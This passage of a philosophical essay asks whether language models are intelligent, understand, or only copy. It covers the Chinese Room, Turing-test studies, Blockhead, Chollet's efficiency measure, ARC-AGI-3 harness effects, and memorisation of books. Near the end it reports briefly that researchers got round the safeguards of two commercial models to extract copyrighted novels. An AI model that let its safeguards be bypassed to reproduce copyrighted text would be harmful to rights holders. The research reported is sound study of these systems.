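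A commenter on the symposium asked Khoo why he needed such a strong argument. Bots in 2020 had no bodies and could not pass for people in conversation, which might already be reason enough to deny them thoughts. Khoo said that he accepted some version of Searle's argument against GPT-3, but that it was perhaps not the best one available. The choice matters more now because weaker reasons like the commenter's can stop applying as systems improve or acquire cameras and robot arms. Searle's argument would still apply, because he would treat the signals from a camera as more symbols for the person in the room to shuffle.

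The critics could be accused of ruling machines out in advance. The charge partly fits Searle, though he excluded only programs and regarded the brain as a kind of machine. Bender and Koller also argue from principle, and they freely call their Java test ridiculous given what the model was trained on, but their conclusion doesn't apply once training includes images or other contact with the world. Vallor rejects the charge outright, since she allows that something quite unlike an animal could do the work of understanding. An argument from principle can also be sound. We know in advance, for example, that no flat map of the globe will get every distance right. The weakness of the Chinese Room argument is that its second premise rests on an intuition many people don't share.

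### Failures on simple questions

In *GPT-3*, Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) looked for questions whose answers would reveal whether a person or a machine was responding. They thought some questions about meaning could do this, because a sensible answer takes understanding and perhaps experience, whereas we can't tell for certain from a mown lawn whether a person or a robot mowed it. GPT-3 could not answer such questions sensibly, so they concluded that it lacked understanding and was as intelligent and insightful as an old typewriter.

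In *Imitating Imitation* (2021), Blunt found the tests behind this conclusion badly designed. Given the prompt "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?", GPT-3 wrote a scene in which a man tells a boy that the answer is ten. But the prompt ended in a stray closing quotation mark, as if a character in a story had just spoken, and GPT-3 continued the story. The older GPT-2 did the same when Blunt gave it that prompt. When he laid the text out as a question followed by the word "Answer", GPT-2 wrote "One" and attributed the remark to the journalist H. L. Mencken. A test about racism had the same fault. GPT-3 continued the prompt as a report of an interview with a racist man, and Floridi and Chiriatti read the output as GPT-3's own opinion.

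Blunt also showed that a single right answer does not show that a model understands, because a few lines of prompt can produce either the sensible answer or the absurd one. He got GPT-2 to answer "One" by first giving it two other questions with that answer, one of them about how giraffes perturb a lion.

Their arithmetic test found a real weakness. GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10, but gave 50,000 as the solution of x + 40,000 = 100,000. Blunt pointed out that Brown and colleagues had already measured this weakness. GPT-3 got 80 per cent of three-digit additions and 94 per cent of three-digit subtractions right, but only about 25 per cent of four-digit additions and 10 per cent of five-digit ones. Only two of the 2,000 subtraction problems appeared with their answers in the training data, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating memorised answers to the rest. This counts against the idea that a model trained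 on form can never learn what an operation does. However, a child who has learned to carry digits can use the same method on longer numbers, while whatever GPT-3 had learned mostly failed on them.

In 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on everyday situations that writers seldom describe. In one, a dinner host finds that the table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 continued the story with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, Marcus later argued that chance alone would never produce such fluent text, but that GPT often attaches properties to the wrong things. It once praised churros, a fried pastry, as surgical instruments because their small size allowed greater precision.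 Some small things do have that advantage, but GPT could not identify which ones. Marcus inferred that it lacks knowledge of how the world works, and he expected such errors wherever a question combined familiar things in an unfamiliar way.

Early in 2022, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. Smith objected to the inconsistency because facts are not random. The answers varied partly because GPT-3 samples them at random. But someone who knew this was dangerous would almost never say yes, and two yeses in four tries suggest that GPT-3 assigned that answer a much higher probability.

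When Smith tried again in March, GPT-3 twice advised against it. It also gave sensible answers about the dinner table and the lemonade, and some other questions got evasive answers one day and good ones the next. Smith knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, and he concluded that they were correcting the answers by hand. OpenAI told the reporter Katyanna Quach that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. Chance may explain the overnight changes. A reader who repeated Smith's question about whether to light a campfire with a match or a bat mostly got "a match", but one answer said that either would do.

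The contractors existed, as Smith said, but he was wrong about their job. They supplied examples and rankings for post-training, so the model produced the better answers itself, though not through text prediction alone. Models that answered Marcus and Davis's questions well after 2020 may also have done so partly because the questions were public online and had entered their training data.

### Explanations that nobody has checked

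By December 2025, Floridi's argument no longer depended on examples of nonsense. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues accept that the best models mostly write coherent explanations, but deny that any reasoning lies behind them. The reasoning they have in mind is inference to the best explanation. A doctor reasoning this way thinks of several diseases that could cause the patient's symptoms, compares how well each accounts for them, and tentatively accepts the best. Bayes' rule is one way to make the comparison exact.

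P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(symptoms | disease) × P(disease)

The rule favours a common disease that usually produces these symptoms. Floridi and colleagues argue that a language model works only with probabilities of text, cannot test a hypothesis against the world, and has learned from human writing what a good explanation looks like. They conclude that it reproduces the appearance of the inference without performing it. When asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention the battery and the oil and then settle on the battery, because writers often end an explanation by picking the most likely cause.

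Assigning probabilities to text differs less from weighing hypotheses than they suggest. In the case note from the beginning, training pushes the model's probability for "meningitis" towards the share of writers who named it. If those writers diagnosed well, the model's probability will be close to the one Bayes' rule gives for the disease. The model may reach it by a shallow method or by something like a real comparison of candidate diagnoses, and drawing a word at random afterwards doesn't show which method it used.

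Floridi and colleagues have a stronger argument about checking conclusions against evidence. A doctor who suspects meningitis orders a lumbar puncture and may change her mind when the result comes back. A model without tools can't do this, and they say it will usually offer an explanation where a careful person would ask for more information. They add that connecting a model to outside sources confirms their point, because the checking then happens outside the model. That is fair as a claim about the model alone, but it would be an odd reason to deny that the whole system reasons, since the doctor relies on an outside laboratory too.

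The critics' reply to good test results is less satisfactory. When a model outperforms people, they suggest that it has probably met similar problems in training, and when it fails, they conclude that it cannot reason, so almost no score could count against their view. They do commit to the claim that people can adapt to a new twist in a familiar puzzle, while a model may fail.

### Which critics predicted failure

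| Critic | What should go wrong |
|---|---|
| Vallor, in the symposium | More powerful versions will fail in the ways GPT-3 did |
| Bender and Koller | A system trained only on text will fail a sensitive enough test, such as A's emergency |
| Montemayor | Odd and biased output will persist until designers give attention a larger role |
| Searle and Khoo | Nothing |
| Marcus | Wrong combinations of things and properties, above all in unfamiliar cases |
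| Floridi and colleagues | Errors on problems with a new twist |

Bender and Koller's prediction is now hard to test because developers train the leading systems on far more than text prediction. Montemayor's prediction has no clear end point, and Vallor's is the boldest. She wrote in the symposium that without understanding, intelligence fails "in precisely the ways that GPT-3 fails", and that the next, more powerful version would fail too. She thought they lacked the ability to build something piece by piece so that it holds together, which GPT-3 could not do for the length of an essay.

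A large piece of software is a good test of that ability, because a function in one file has to work with the code that calls it from hundreds of other files. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how AI agents translated Bun, his program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He says the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

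The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the rewrite was done. Sumner divided the work among four groups of 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, which ran in parallel for about two days. Every change went through two adversarial reviews before it entered the code. Nothing compiled at the end of this stage, so Claude spent roughly another 12 hours working through about 1,600 errors. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's released coding tool and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. His finding confirms that people use the new Bun, but it doesn't show how good the code is.

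If Vallor meant that no later language model would produce a large work whose parts fit together, she was wrong. But she could fairly object that the model Sumner used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, is much more than an enlarged GPT-3. It had further training after text prediction, and it had tools. The compiler reported errors, and Bun's existing tests, which don't depend on the language Bun is written in, showed whether the translation behaved like the original. The agents also had a growing record of earlier work in the code, which each new change had to fit, so they didn't start afresh as GPT-3 did. These additions supply some of what Vallor and Floridi found missing and suggest that text prediction alone might not have been enough.

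The job also suited a machine unusually well. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that changed the program's behaviour as little as possible, so the old program already determined nearly everything the new one should do. People had spent five years working that out by arguing over features and learning what other programmers needed. This is the social labour Vallor describes, and the agents used its results without having taken part in it. Sumner, not the agents, decided that Bun should move to Rust, and he had reasons to care whether it worked.

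Vallor's magazine essay is easier to reconcile with the port than her symposium piece is. In the essay, she calls understanding a component of "human intelligence", where she had earlier written only "intelligence", and she drops the forecast about the next version. She expects "more stable, adaptable and robust forms of unthinking intelligence" to replace GPT-3. On this view, a program can write half a million lines of competent code without understanding any of it. But she then needs to explain what understanding adds to the work, beyond its value to the people who do it. Its contribution might show in maintaining Bun over several years, when users want incompatible things and there is no earlier version to copy.

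## The view that the answer depends on the criterion of intelligence

If a program can be competent without understanding, as Vallor's later essay implies, the question of whether it is intelligent may have no single answer. Several writers took this view of GPT-3 from the start, holding that the models have some of what the word "intelligence" covers but not all of it.

In the 2020 symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers considered intelligence, consciousness and agency separately. He thought GPT-3 showed at least a weak form of intelligence, if we measure intelligence by behaviour, because it managed tasks in many fields without being programmed for them. He was open to its being conscious in some very simple way. But he thought it did not look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text, and he compared it to a chameleon that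 can take the shape of many agents. In the same symposium, Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave an example of GPT-3 taking on different characters. It writes praise of science if the prompt introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, and criticism of science if the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

Chalmers called understanding the big question and left it open. GPT-3 did many things that would require understanding in a person, but it never connected its words to perception or action. He suspected that such systems would force us to "fragment and re-engineer" our concepts. A doctor who understands meningitis can describe the disease, recognise it in a sick child and explain it to the child's parents. These abilities usually occur together in people, so we have been able to call them all "understanding". GPT-3 had some ability to describe the disease but could not recognise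 it in a child, because it could not see.

Regina Rini, another philosopher in the symposium, saw GPT-3 as a statistical abstraction of millions of minds. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans developed a related view in 2025, arguing that large models are a cultural technology, like writing or print, that lets people draw on what others have learned. On this view, asking whether a model is as clever as a lawyer is a little like asking whether a law library is. The comparison explains where a model's insight may have come from, but it explains less well what the model adds, because a model, unlike a library, can draft a reply to a new letter.

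Premise 4 refers to "a reasonable criterion of intelligence", so on these writers' view, anyone defending it has to choose a criterion. The models do much better on some of the four main candidates than on others.

### Passing for a person

Turing's criterion concerns behaviour alone. In the usual version of his 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass for human, and the machine succeeds if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. He reasoned that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, so we would need a reason to deny it to a machine that did the same. Millière and Buckner report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that Turing expected an average interrogator to have less than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

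Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person on one side of a split screen and a machine on the other. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with two prompts each. The minimal prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human and some background, such as recent news. The longer prompt added a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly writes fewer than five words at a time. For comparison, the researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They analysed 1,023 games.

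| Machine | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human almost three-quarters of the time. Even with the minimal prompt, it met the standard in Turing's forecast, because interrogators correctly identified the person in only 64 per cent of games.

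The same table is a reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, yet it did no better. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving its reasoning. It included an instruction not to claim wide knowledge, which was useful because interrogators tended to be right when they identified the human as the one who didn't know something. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk.

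Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures likeness to people, and intelligence at most indirectly. But they deny that tricks of style explain the result, because the machine must seem more human than an actual person who is also trying to convince the interrogator. This reply is only partly convincing, because style may well decide between the witnesses if neither faces a hard question. Turing had in mind questions about subjects such as chess and mathematics. Interrogators who made strange remarks or tried to override the model's instructions were right more often than others, so longer games with practised interrogators might have gone differently.

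### How the answers come about

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect conversational performance would not be enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagined a large, clever team that works out in advance a good reply to anything an interrogator might say at any point in a conversation. A machine, now called Blockhead, looks up the conversation so far in a stored table and prints the team's reply. Block concluded that any intelligence the replies show belongs to the team, and that intelligence depends partly on the process behind the behaviour. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent.

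Suppose an interrogator types 100 words in five minutes and ten different words would make sense at each point. The table fixes the machine's replies, so its size depends only on the interrogator's choices, and it would need about 10^100 entries.

possible conversations = 10 × 10 × … × 10 (100 times) = 10¹⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10²⁰ entries. Even if each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold a complete reply, the model would run out of room before the interrogator's twelfth word.

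GPT-3 therefore cannot be a Blockhead in general and must compute most of its replies from something much more compact, though contamination may have left it with stored answers to particular test questions. Millière and Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis, which testers have to rule out before crediting a model with anything better. They think the evidence rules it out as a full account, since models can blend patterns from their training data into new text as well as repeat that data.

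Tim Maudlin, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers the size of the table irrelevant. He argues that if an unintelligent system could give good answers at all, good answers are not enough to establish intelligence, and that language models show such a system need not be bigger than the universe. The last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he has to prove. An opponent will say that a system that can answer as well as the table in so little space has found the regularities in the conversations, and that finding them is a large part of what we mean by intelligence.

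Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but her glance is weaker evidence if she knows that people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, we should give less weight to how human a program sounds when we know that engineers built it to produce human-sounding text. This is a good reason to test the program harder than we would test a person, though a sceptic should be able to name a test that would be hard enough.

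Testers can learn something about process from behaviour if they look beyond the final answer. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups' verdicts often matched, but people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when evidence was thin, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. That difference matters in a doctor, and because it shows in behaviour, a more careful version of Turing's test could detect it without examining the model's internals.

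The process criterion is hard to apply because nobody can yet say which processes qualify. Requiring the brain's process would exclude an intelligent alien, and neuroscientists don't know in enough detail what that process is. Block's example avoids this difficulty only because looking up answers in a stored table so clearly doesn't qualify. His argument rules out that kind of machine but is little help in judging a network that no one has fully interpreted.

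### Breadth and the claim in *Nature*

A criterion that excluded only stored tables would count a pocket calculator as intelligent, because it computes its answers, even though it can do only a narrow range of tasks. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They formalized this as a weighted sum of the agent's performance across environments.

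intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V, summed over all computable environments

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this is the best case anyone has made for a universal notion of intelligence.

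No one can calculate the score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weighting also looks odd when applied to skilled work. Describing a hospital ward would take an enormously long program, so being excellent at running one would add almost nothing to the score. A defender can answer that the formula is an ideal for practical tests to approximate, and that an agent able to succeed in every simple environment would need general learning abilities that it could also use on a ward. The second claim is a prediction that might be wrong about a particular machine.

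GPT-3's most surprising feature was its range of abilities. Chalmers noted that it could write programs from a few informal instructions and play chess and Go, though neither especially well. But Askell wrote that it was far from human level on most tasks and struggled to tell whether a passage implied a statement or contradicted it.

By February 2026, some researchers thought the models had depth too. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, answered yes. The four, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, began from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They required breadth across fields and strong performance within them, but no perfection, since no individual person masters everything. Erika Johnson's summary for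 the University of California sets out their three levels of evidence:

1. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral problems in several fields and is competent at creative and practical work.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that the leading models already reach the first two levels, and that hardly any people reach the third. They argue that if we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than this, it is unfair to deny it to the models.

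Their critics disagree about what else intelligence requires. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold to the older standard of Legg and Hutter. They say the models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set problems and correct mistakes. They also cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately when key inputs were missing, then became unstable after small changes to the questions. This suggests that the models were relying on something other than the patient's details. Finally, they argue that the economic effects are weak, citing a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is poor evidence about intelligence, since firms can also be slow to make use of able people.

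Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, wrote that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Chen and colleagues grant that the models don't do this unprompted, but compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked and could still be intelligent. The comparison shows that a thing can be intelligent without acting on its own, but not that it would have general intelligence, which was Conner's question. A lawyer who answers every question well but never notices that the client has asked the wrong one lacks a skill that clients pay for.

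Another commenter, Daniel Story, argued that the comment in *Nature* shifts its definition of intelligence. It starts from the tasks people can do, then calls it biased towards humans to include tasks that need a body. Its four authors reply that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating through text and synthesised speech. The example supports their point about movement, but Hawking had learned about the world by living in it, so his case is weak evidence about a system that never has.

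In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. He writes that no one has an alternative explanation for human intelligence, whereas the known mechanism of token prediction is enough to explain what the models do. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if that mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This criterion is too strict, because a doctor would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists could explain her every word by the firing of her neurons. Token prediction also explains less than he supposes. Leon Bergen, one of the four people whose comment Vannacci was answering, says that researchers do not understand why these systems succeeded.

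In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that anything that works in the right way has a mind, whatever it is made of. He is right that the claim depends on some such theory. But a machine's results will not persuade a critic who rejects functionalism altogether, as Searle did.

### Learning from little

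A system can be good at many things because someone trained it on each of them. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His formula is long, but a simplified form keeps the main idea.

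intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two students start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after ten hours and the other after a hundred, the faster learner has the higher intelligence score.

GPT-3 looks poor by this measure if its training counts as experience. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how much data models need, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, 1,500 times as many, and still wrote worse than most adults. Google's later model PaLM 2 trained on 3.6 trillion, about 18,000 times the human figure. People also learn by looking at and handling things, which a token count leaves out. But the essay points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens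 of language and are fully intelligent. A child also starts with what evolution has supplied, which counts as "prior knowledge" and which nobody knows how to convert into tokens.

Larger networks learn more from the same data. According to the essay, the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. In the usual equations, however, a model's loss is the sum of one term that shrinks as the network grows and another that shrinks as the data grows. Adding parameters reduces only the first term, so the loss from having too little data remains.

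GPT-3 does better if only the examples in its prompt are counted, not its training data. Askell made up a language called Roish, gave GPT-3 a few examples, and found that it had picked up the rule. However, she doubted that anyone can easily tell whether a model is generalising to a new task or combining things it has already seen.

Chen and colleagues reject learning efficiency as a requirement for intelligence. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level, they say, plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but if both took up law, most of us would expect the faster learner to do better, and Chollet's measure is meant to capture that difference in learning ability. People use "intelligent" both for what someone can do and for how quickly they learn it, so the dispute is partly about which meaning to keep.

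The ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure learning with as little reliance on prior knowledge as possible. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve every task in the second version. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, under a tight limit on computing costs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports, however, that by the launch of the third version in March 2026, AI scores on the first two were close to the maximum, largely because of software that developers had built around the models.

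ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took, so a system that reaches the goal by blind trial does badly. For the same reason, an ordinary person scores below 100 per cent. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

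The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time, and it scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material, it scored 38.3 per cent. The company has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is reasonable, since nobody would test a person by erasing their memory after each move.

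On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games that are not public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9 per cent under the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter harness and 35.2 per cent under the Standard harness. The latter was twice its score at the "low" setting, perhaps because a model that does no private reasoning loses less when the harness discards that reasoning.

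The two scores are useful for different comparisons. Measuring progress between models requires holding the harness constant. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent under the second harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did so too. The second harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Under it, Astra at its maximum setting took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

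This comes close to meeting Chollet's criterion within a single game. But the test counts only the experience gained in the game, while his measure also divides by everything the system had beforehand, which for Astra includes all its training. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar ones. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

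### Four criteria applied to two generations

| Criterion | GPT-3 in 2020 | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: can it pass for a person? | No. Chalmers thought it closer than any earlier system, but not close. | Yes, in five-minute chats with lay interrogators. GPT-4.5 had already passed in 2025. |
| Process: does it work out its answers in the right way? | Too small to be a stored table. What it did instead was largely unknown. | Unsettled, because critics and defenders disagree about which processes qualify. |
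| Breadth: can it achieve goals in many settings? | Broad but shallow, and below people on most tasks | Expert level in many fields, say Chen and colleagues. Weak on goals of its own, say Quattrociocchi and colleagues. |
| Efficiency: does it learn new skills from little? | A few examples in a prompt could be enough, after 1,500 times a person's exposure to language | Astra learns new games in fewer moves than most people, after very extensive training. |

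The right-hand column also reflects post-training and tools. Breadth is probably the most suitable criterion for premise 4, because it excludes the calculator, includes the competent but unimaginative solicitor, and concerns what the work requires. A client doesn't normally care how much language her solicitor learned from, but she may care how efficiently the solicitor learns if her case is the first under a new statute and there are no similar earlier cases.

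A system could satisfy all four of these criteria without satisfying Vallor's, which is understanding as a shared and lifelong labour.

### Whether the bar keeps rising

Defenders of the models complain that critics replace each standard a machine meets with a harder one. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* states this complaint in its title. The definition of intelligence also has commercial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, and the magazine asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

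Critics can answer that the early tests were poor proxies for intelligence. People once took good chess as a sign of general intelligence because good players were clever in other ways too. Then programmers built machines that played superbly and could do nothing else. This showed that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence, and it would have been foolish to keep the test just because machines had passed it. The Turing test is a similarly poor proxy if a chatbot from the 1960s can do as well as GPT-4o.

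The answer is good when the critic can describe how a system might pass the old test without having what the test was meant to measure. It also helps if the critic said so before a system passed. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. But it also expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, and it now says it was wrong about that.

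Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that the critics have kept to the standard of 2007, while enthusiasts have lowered it by redefining general intelligence as good benchmark scores or the ability to do profitable work. They have a point about the benchmarks. But an unchanged standard can still be too high for its purpose, and one way to find out is to apply it to people. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation for the next version of its benchmark. Such tests may be a good way to track the progress of machines, but most solicitors and many good doctors would fail them, and nobody concludes that those people lack intelligence.

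## Whether the models copy or compose

To test a machine for open-ended innovation, a judge must be able to tell new ideas from borrowed ones, and critics have long suspected that language models only borrow. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. The claim about meaning repeats Bender and Koller's argument about form, but researchers who have the training text can check whether the models copy from it.

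The claim is more damaging the longer the pieces are. Every novelist reuses words, and most reuse short phrases, so a model that combined pieces of that size would be doing nothing unusual, but one that copied whole paragraphs would be plagiarising.

Recombining old material can also be creative. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) builds on the philosopher Margaret Boden's division of creativity into three kinds. Combinatorial creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a cook does with ingredients. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he stopped writing music in keys.

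The usual measures detect only some of this. Counting word sequences can reveal new combinations of words, but not of ideas. Comparing many answers to one prompt roughly shows how widely a model explores. Neither method would detect a change of rules, because a program that searches for matching text has no record of the original rules.

### Counting shared word sequences

To measure copying, researchers look up every n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) of a text in a large reference corpus, ideally the one the model trained on, and repeat the search for longer and longer runs. For example, the longest pieces of the sentence "The old judge folded the letter like a tired map" found in the corpus might be "the old judge folded", "folded the letter like a", "like a tired" and "map".

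| n | n-grams in the sentence | Found in the corpus | Share found | Words outside every match of n words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 10% |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

At five words, the only match is "folded the letter like a", which covers half of the sentence and leaves half outside. If the whole sentence were in the corpus, the share found would stay at 100 per cent at every length. The last column is the measure that *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) uses in its Creativity Index. The index adds up this measure over a range of lengths, so a higher score means less overlap with existing text.

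Lu and colleagues gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and three open models the first sentence of a novel extract, poem or speech and had them continue it. They then checked the continuations and published human work for matches in a corpus of 900 million web documents. The human texts scored 52 per cent higher for novels, 31 per cent higher for poems and 115 per cent higher for speeches. When the researchers also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 103 per cent. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

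Some of the overlap comes from post-training. Human-feedback training lowered the models' originality scores by 30 per cent when only exact matches counted, but by only 9 per cent when paraphrases counted too. Lu and colleagues suspect that this training taught the models a style people like. A model trained only to predict text, as GPT-3 was, may therefore reuse less wording than the chatbots most people know.

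The researchers compare language models to DJs who remix existing tracks, and skilled authors to composers. The index is weak evidence for such a sharp contrast, because scores also vary a good deal among people. *The Hunger Games* scored 35 per cent higher than *Twilight*, a wider gap than the one between the poets and the models, yet nobody concludes that *Twilight* is a remix. The researchers also deliberately chose accomplished writers, and an ordinary writer might score much closer to the models.

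### Whole books from memory

Longer copies are better evidence for the parrot view. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the 50 tokens' probabilities, so even if each were 0.9, the result would be only about 0.5 per cent. The probabilities are much lower for ordinary prose, so a product of any appreciable size is a sign of memorisation. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least one in a thousand.

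Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), this model reproduced hundreds of pages of Orwell's novel nearly word for word when prompted with only the first sentence.

Companies add safeguards against this to the systems they sell. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four such systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The most they recovered of the first Harry Potter novel was 96 per cent of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the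 other two. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less.

A model can memorize a whole novel, so a reader who admires a passage may be admiring somebody else's work. But a model that can recite a text on request may still compose original text when writing normally. To find out whether it does, we have to examine what it writes when nobody has asked it to recite.

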